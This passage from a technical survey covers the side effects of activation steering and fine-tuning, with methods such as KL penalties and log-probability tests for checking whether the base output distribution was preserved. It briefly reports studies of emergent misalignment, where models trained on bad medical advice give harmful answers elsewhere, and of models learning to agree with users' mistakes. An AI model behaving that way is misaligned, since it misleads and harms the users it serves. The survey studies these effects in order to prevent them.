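For each steered behaviour, 22 to 33 of the possible side effects (33% to 50%) were statistically significant. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed ratings by about 0.007. A single pattern, in which outputs became more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

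Some of these effects would occur even under an ideal tilt, because correlated properties move together. But covariance is symmetric, so if a small tilt toward behaviour A raises B, a small tilt toward B should also raise A. Ong and colleagues found opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both effects were significant. Steering one Gemma model toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. This is good evidence that steering has effects an ideal tilt would not.

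The asymmetry also undermines the common safety check of comparing the directions of two steering vectors. Their similarity is the same in both orders, so it can't predict effects that reverse when the order does. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in effects. A low similarity to the vector for refusing harmful requests did not show that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

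Ong and colleagues forecast the side effects of steering from ordinary, unsteered outputs. They fit one linear formula to predict how a change at the steered layer will appear at a later layer, and another to estimate each behaviour's rating from that later layer. Applying both to a steering vector gives a forecast for every behaviour. For the largest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast direction was right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method was worse at predicting the size of effects than a ranking of behaviours by how much they usually change, but that ranking requires earlier steering experiments.

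These results depend on the AI judge's ratings. A second AI judge largely agreed with those ratings, but human raters matched the first judge's ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours.

### Reducing side effects

One way to limit effects on unrelated behaviour is to choose a less disruptive steering vector. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty on the vector's length with one that weights each direction by how large the model's activations usually are along it. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) traces some of the damage to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Some steering vectors redirect attention to the wrong tokens, and the paper's method, SKOP, aims to reduce this.

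*STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the layer that receives the steering vector. It replaces part of that layer with a new component trained with three aims: steering should produce the wanted behaviour, it should cause little KL divergence from the original model on a set of protected prompts, and the model should behave as before when steering is off. Developers can then fit steering vectors by their usual method.

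In the tests, the vectors made models more willing to accept correction, and the protected prompts were harmful requests. With one steering method, the share of harmful requests that Gemma-3-4B fulfilled fell from 42% to 14% on three datasets not used in training, with little change in its willingness to accept correction. Other steering methods sometimes lost some control over that willingness. The tests didn't protect any other kind of prompt, so the results don't show whether the method also protects unrelated abilities.

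### KL penalties on unrelated prompts

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained to give bad medical advice also starts giving harmful answers on other subjects. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tried to confine the change to medicine. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of good behaviour on other prompts to preserve its behaviour outside medicine.

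Mixing these examples into the training data didn't help, and slightly worsened behaviour outside medicine. Giving them more weight helped but weakened the medical training. The best trade-offs came from a KL penalty toward the original model on the 300 prompts, and from DPO with good and bad answers to them. The penalty probably worked better than mixing because it trains the model to match the original model's whole distribution on those prompts, while mixing trains it toward particular answers that may not have come from the original model.

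In a second experiment, a small Gemma model was trained to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user was never wrong. It learned the task but also began to agree with users' mistakes. A KL penalty again looked promising, but projecting away the part of each update that conflicted with the protective examples gave the best trade-off. The results varied widely between runs. Protection also depended on the choice of prompts, and examples about capital cities did not stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors.

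*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found, by contrast, that mixing in carefully selected safety data worked best overall. Its KL penalty removed about 95% of the misalignment outside the training subject but made it harder to learn tasks that required large changes to the original model. The choice of data probably explains much of the disagreement, since mixing also worked better for Azarbal and colleagues when the safety dataset was more diverse.

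In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), raising the weight of a KL penalty from 0.5 to 5 reduced a Qwen model's rate of misaligned answers from 26% to 3.6%, but also lowered its accuracy on the training task from 99% to 88%. A penalty that applied only when the activations drifted too far in one monitored direction reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy, but this method requires knowing which direction to monitor.

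Mixing examples of the exact skill to preserve into the training data can work well, if the developer has them. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), training a Mistral model on a new coding task reduced its accuracy on an old one from 100% to 5%. With examples of the old task mixed in, accuracy stayed at 98%. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a simple theoretical account, in which a model combines an old and a new behaviour. Training only on new data reduces the old behaviour's share of the model to zero, while training on mixed data makes that share equal to the proportion of old examples in the data.

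### Predicting forgetting from KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. This is useful because developers rarely have examples of everything a model should retain, and measuring this divergence doesn't require them. In their image classifier, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and 93% when computed in the opposite order, from the trained model to the base model. As with steering vectors, the size of an internal change was a poor guide to its effect. Changes in the activations explained only 52% to 55% of the variation, and changes in the weights 34% to 58%.

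They also found that reinforcement learning forgot less than fine-tuning on fixed answers, even without a KL penalty. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well. The advantage therefore seems to come from using the model's own outputs. Keeping only the correct ones moves the model toward a filtered version of its original distribution, which is the closest distribution to the original that always gives correct answers.

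Later work supports this explanation only in part. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation, which trains a model to match the predictions it makes when it can also see a solution or feedback. The model trains on its own outputs, but its target isn't the closest successful distribution. They prove that the resulting KL divergence is generally larger than that of the tilt with the same success rate. After training on four tasks in sequence, self-distillation had reduced tool-use accuracy from 49% to 10%, while GRPO remained above the original model in every category.

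Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report an apparent counterexample. Their reinforcement-learning model forgot less than a fine-tuned one despite a larger KL divergence from the base model. It also kept 68% of the attention heads that the base model had used for the task, compared with 52% for the fine-tuned model. However, the experiment doesn't directly test the original claim, because they measured KL on other tasks instead of the new one and started reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model. It also used only one small model. Together with the weaker correlation in *Retaining by Doing*, the evidence suggests that KL on the new task is a useful warning sign but can't show which abilities will suffer.

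### How a small average can hide a large change

Most of these studies average KL divergence over prompts. An average of 0.005 nats could mean a tiny change on every prompt, or 5 nats on one prompt in a thousand and none on the rest. Five nats is enough to raise the probability of an answer from 0.7% to almost 100%.

If the average KL divergence is 0.005 nats, at most 0.5% of prompts can have a divergence of 1 nat or more. But this limit applies only to the mix of prompts that the average covers, and a small sample may miss the prompts with high divergence. *Retaining by Doing* estimated KL from 100 examples. If one prompt in a thousand is affected, a sample of that size has about a 90% chance of containing none.

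Averages over benchmarks can also hide losses on individual tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics by self-distillation, its average accuracy over ten benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but its accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 81.6% to 74.5%. The largest losses were on tasks moderately similar to the training data. Accuracy mostly rose on very similar tasks and mostly held steady or rose on very different ones. A developer looking for hidden losses should therefore start with prompts that resemble the steered task but call for different behaviour.

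## Checking whether the base distribution was preserved

Successful steering changes the base model, so a check has to separate the changes that the requirement needs from all the others. The check first measures the pass rate. If the true rate is near 90%, 1,000 outputs are enough to estimate it to within about 2 percentage points. The check then compares the base model a with the steered model q, separately for passing and failing outputs. This comparison needs outputs from both models for the same prompts, with the same sampling settings.

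### Splitting the KL divergence into rate and shape

Let A₁ and μ be the pass rates of the base and steered models. Let a⁺ and q⁺ be the two models conditioned on passing, and a⁻ and q⁻ the same models conditioned on failing. For a passing output, q(y) = μ q⁺(y) and a(y) = A₁ a⁺(y), so

ln( q(y)/a(y) ) = ln( μ/A₁ ) + ln( q⁺(y)/a⁺(y) ).

Failing outputs follow the same rule with 1 − μ and 1 − A₁. Averaging over the steered model's outputs gives the same split of KL divergence as for Jeffrey's rule, with passing and failing outputs as the two groups:

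KL(q ‖ a) = [ μ ln(μ/A₁) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − A₁)) ] + μ KL(q⁺ ‖ a⁺) + (1 − μ) KL(q⁻ ‖ a⁻).

The bracket is the rate cost, and the other two terms measure changes of shape within the groups.

In the five-output example, 98% of outputs from q = (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01) pass, compared with 50% from a = (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25). Among passing outputs, the shares change from (0.20, 0.44, 0.36) under a to (0.051, 0.051, 0.898) under q, a divergence of 0.641 nats.

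| Part | Calculation | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.98 ln(0.98/0.50) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.50) | 0.595 |
| Shape, passing outputs | 0.98 × 0.641 | 0.628 |
| Shape, failing outputs | 0.02 × 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.223 |

So 0.60 nats pay for the higher pass rate, and the other 0.63 are distortion.

For a language model, we compute d = ln q(y) − ln a(y) for each steered output by adding up token log-probabilities. The average of d over passing outputs, minus ln(μ/A₁), estimates KL(q⁺ ‖ a⁺). In the example this is 1.314 − 0.673 = 0.641. The result depends on a good estimate of the base rate A₁, since an estimate that is 10% too low makes the distortion look about 0.1 nats too small.

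Without the split, the ranking of two models can depend on the choice of divergence. Kruszewski and colleagues derive a similar split for divergences from the filtered model and give an example with two passing outputs that should be equally likely. The first model keeps them equally likely, but only 66% of its outputs pass. The second model's outputs pass 90% of the time, but one of the two passing outputs is eight times as likely as the other. The first model is closer to the target under forward KL (0.42 against 0.57), while the second is closer under the α-divergence at α = 0.9 (1.33 against 3.47).

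### The log-probability test

If steering preserved the shape, every passing output satisfies

ln q(y) = ln a(y) + ln(μ/A₁).

A plot of ln q against ln a for passing outputs is then a straight line with slope 1. A steeper slope means sharpening, where probability has moved from unlikely outputs to likely ones, and a shallower slope means flattening. With a graded score, we subtract λ r(y) from ln q(y) before plotting.

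The scatter around the line matters as much as the slope. In the five-output example, the best line through the three passing outputs has a slope of 1.10, which looks nearly ideal, but it explains only 7% of the variation. With long texts, the line can fit very well even if individual outputs have moved by several nats, because longer outputs have lower probabilities under both models. Plotting d against ln a(y) is safer and should give a flat line with no spread.

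The probabilities also have to match the sampling settings. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a two-token model in which halving the temperature gives a slope of about 2 without any training.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted such a slope for a 50-million-parameter chess model in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained the model on human games, fine-tuned it on puzzles with worked-out lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning. A chess position has few legal moves, so they could estimate each move's probability by averaging over 128 sampled reasoning traces. The slope relative to the fine-tuned model rose from 0.99 after 50 steps of reinforcement learning to 1.13 after 750. The share of variation explained fell from 68% to 56%, and the entropy of the move choices fell from 1.37 to 0.71.

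Sharpening was therefore only part of the change. On hard puzzles, training raised the probability of some correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also reinforced some wrong moves that were already the most likely. The fit is an imperfect test of ratio preservation because it included all legal moves, and even an ideal tilt would lift the one correct move in each position above the line. Estimating probabilities from 128 traces also adds scatter. A useful control is to split one model's traces in half and fit one half against the other.

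### Finding lost outputs

Samples from the steered model rarely include the outputs that steering has suppressed. If steering cuts a proof's probability from 1% to 0.01%, there is a 90% chance that the proof won't appear in 1,000 samples. KL(q ‖ a) is not very sensitive to such losses either. If a model drops a tenth of the filtered distribution's probability mass and keeps the rest in proportion, KL(q ‖ a) is only ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats.

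You can't detect collapse by checking only that a model's outputs are probable under the base model. GRPO produced 16 identical proofs of one theorem, and Kruszewski and colleagues found that this proof was highly probable under the base model, so it would pass the check.

The remedy is to draw outputs from the base model, keep those that pass, and compute d for them too. If the shape is intact, d equals ln(μ/A₁) for all of them. In the five-output example that value is 0.67, but output 2 has d = −1.48, so it is 8.6 times rarer than it should be.

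These samples also give a measure of distortion that doesn't require the base rate. The average of d over the steered model's passing outputs, minus its average over the base model's passing outputs, equals

KL(q⁺ ‖ a⁺) + KL(a⁺ ‖ q⁺).

The term ln(μ/A₁) cancels. In the example, the sum is 0.641 + 0.892 = 1.533 nats, and only the second term grows quickly when outputs disappear.

An average can still hide a few large losses, so it helps to report the share of filtered base outputs that have become at least N times rarer than they should be. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) calls this share, as a function of N, the coverage profile. In the example it is 64% at N = 3 and 44% at N = 5. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) shows that estimates of this share can be unreliable when many ratios lie close to N, so a developer should use several thresholds.

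### Attributes, entropy and coverage

Some distortions are easier to understand as changes in an unconstrained attribute, such as language, length or solution method. As the science stories showed, an attribute's overall share can change even under an ideal target, but its share among passing outputs and its share among failing outputs should each stay the same.

Suppose again that outputs 1 and 4 are in verse. Among passing outputs, the share of verse falls from 20% to 5%, so the shape changed. But the KL divergence calculated only from whether outputs are in verse is 0.09 nats, compared with the full 0.64. Sorting outputs into categories cannot increase KL divergence. This rule is called the data-processing inequality, and *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) applies it to a similar comparison. A large change in an attribute is therefore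 evidence of distortion, but distortion can also occur with only a small change.

The right reference value for the steered model's entropy is the entropy of the ideal tilt, not that of the base model. In the example, the base model has an entropy of 1.57 nats, but the ideal tilt with a 98% pass rate has only 1.14 because it removes most failing outputs. The steered model's entropy of 0.50 is therefore too low by 0.64 nats, not by the 1.07 that a comparison with the base model would give. Entropy also stays the same when two outputs swap probabilities, so this check would miss that change.

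Another option is the Gini–Simpson index, the chance that two random draws differ. For the lemmas used in Lean proofs, Kruszewski and colleagues measured 0.88 before training, 0.67 after GRPO without a KL penalty, and 0.86 after α-DPG with α = 0.25.

Measures based on wording can be misleading. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in a post-trained one, while a score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

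Coverage measures count how many known solutions or types of solution appear in a sample, so they also depend on the pass rate. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tracked a model through 11 checkpoints of reinforcement learning, with 320 attempts at each of 150 problems. The share of workable operation types that appeared among correct answers rose from 18% in the base model to 54% at step 50, then fell to 25% at step 275. The base model's figure was probably low because it solved so few problems, so the difference between 18% and 25% is not good evidence that training broadened the model's answers. On the 58 problems solved at both step 50 and step 275, coverage fell from 94% to 65%. A fair comparison uses the same problems and the same number of passing outputs from each model.

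### How many outputs to sample

To estimate a share s to within a margin e with 95% confidence, we need about

n = 3.84 × s(1 − s) / e²

independent outputs. Filtered base samples are expensive because most base outputs may fail.

| Share among passing outputs | Margin (percentage points) | Passing outputs needed | Base draws if 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| 10% | 1 | 3,500 | 35,000 |
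| 1% | 0.2 | 9,500 | 95,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 96,000 | 960,000 |

Estimating the difference between two models to the same margin takes about twice as many outputs from each as estimating one model's share. Detecting a drop takes fewer outputs than measuring it precisely. About 4,700 passing outputs per model give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an output type's share from 1% to 0.5%. If an output type never appears in n draws, its share is probably below 3/n.

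Guarantees that cover many categories and prompts at once need far more data. *GenOS* (2026) proves a worst-case bound on the error in the estimated total variation distance between two models' output distributions. For five categories, 100 prompts and a maximum error of 0.05, the bound requires about 53,000 outputs per prompt from each model. Typical errors are smaller. With five equally common categories, the shares estimated from 1,000 outputs are typically within a total variation distance of about 0.025 of the true shares.

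The number of steered outputs needed to estimate KL accurately depends on how much d varies. In the five-output example, about 1,600 steered outputs are enough to estimate the total KL to within 0.05 nats. Estimates for long texts usually need more outputs.

Two mistakes make results look more certain than they are. The first is sampling many outputs from a few prompts, which reveals little about other prompts. Adding prompts is usually better than adding outputs per prompt. The second is testing many attributes without correcting for the number of tests. If steering changed none of 20 independent attributes, a developer who tests each at the 5% level still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

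### When only samples are available

When a company provides a model's outputs but not their probabilities, we can still measure pass rates and attribute shares. To test whether steering preserved the shape of the base distribution, we keep only the passing outputs from the base and steered models and check whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. Filtering first keeps the intended change in pass rate from affecting the comparison.

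*DiFR* (2025) describes Model Equality Testing, which scores how closely pairs of texts match, character by character or token by token. If two models have the same output distribution, pairs with one text from each model match as well on average as pairs from a single model. Shuffling the model labels on the texts many times shows how large a gap can arise by chance. For a numerical feature of the text, *You've Changed* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the feature's whole distribution instead of just its average.

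A rank test is possible when the base model's probabilities are available but the steered model's are not. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) draws one output per prompt from the unknown model (here, the steered one) and many, typically 100, from the reference model (the base). It scores them all with the reference model and records the rank of the unknown model's output. Identical models give uniformly distributed ranks, while a sharpened model's outputs tend to rank near the top. The test can miss shifts in probability between outputs that the base model scores similarly.

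Repeated sampling can also recover missing probabilities. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) estimates each next-token probability from the token's frequency in m draws after the same text. This would allow the slope test, but a 500-token output with m = 1,000 requires 500,000 draws. Any token that never appears in the draws gets an estimated probability of zero, which makes its log probability negative infinity.

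With enough samples, all these tests will reject almost any trained model, because training never reproduces a distribution exactly, so the size of the difference is more informative than whether a test rejects the model.

### Comparisons of base and post-trained models

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks that require using tools over several steps, with up to 128 attempts per task. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

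| Tasks | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0% | 26% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44% |

Some tasks in the last row may still be solvable, since a task with a 1% success rate has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row. But an ideal tilt toward success would not lower the success rate on any task, so the increase in unsolved tasks is not an inevitable effect of the tilt.

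Oh and colleagues also define a "sharpening tax", which compares how much the base and post-trained models gain from extra attempts. It was positive at 128 attempts in 36 of 42 cases. This is weaker evidence of distortion, because even an ideal tilt leaves less to gain from extra attempts. Unlike the post-trained models, the base models also had a helpful system prompt and more lenient parsing of their tool calls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights.

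*The Invisible Leash* (2025) found smaller losses. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the models trained with reinforcement learning could still solve 93% to 99% of the questions that their base models could solve, although they lost more questions than they gained. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes that whether a model appears able to solve a task depends on the sampling budget and the test distribution.

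Karouzos and colleagues studied which training stages reduced diversity in 13 Olmo 3 models. In one branch, fine-tuning on reasoning written by two other models removed 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning, and later stages changed little. A branch with more varied data had lost 38% after fine-tuning and lost another 23% of the base level in preference training. Models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%, but they were much less accurate. Diversity didn't recover when the reasoning models answered without reasoning first. A developer who checks only the reinforcement-learning stage could miss most of the change.

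Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that output diversity rose with model size in base models but fell with size in post-trained models. In Oh and colleagues' WebShop tests, the 31-billion-parameter base model overtook its post-trained version after about 3 attempts, but the 4-billion-parameter base model had not overtaken its post-trained version after 128.

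### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate below target | Strength too low, or base rate overestimated | Measure the base rate again and recalculate λ |
| KL well above the rate cost | Changed proportions among passing or failing outputs | Compute the two shape terms separately |
| Slope above 1 | Sharpening in training, or a low sampling temperature | Repeat with both models at temperature 1 |
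| Slope near 1 with wide scatter | Uneven changes, or noisy probability estimates | Fit two halves of one model's estimates against each other |
| Steered outputs look normal, but many filtered base outputs have very low d | Mode collapse | Compute the coverage profile at several thresholds |
| Pass@1 rises while pass@k falls | Lost solutions on hard prompts | List prompts that are no longer solved and sample them more |
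| An attribute changes overall but not within groups | Correlation with the requirement | Compare the change with (μ − A₁)(s₁ − s₀) |
| An attribute changes among passing outputs | Distortion in training, or a score that favours the attribute | Score pairs of outputs that differ only in that attribute |
| Wording varies but meaning does not | Collapse onto a few ideas | Group outputs by meaning and compare the shares |
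| Low average KL, but complaints about certain prompts | Large changes on a few prompts | Rank prompts by their own KL divergence |
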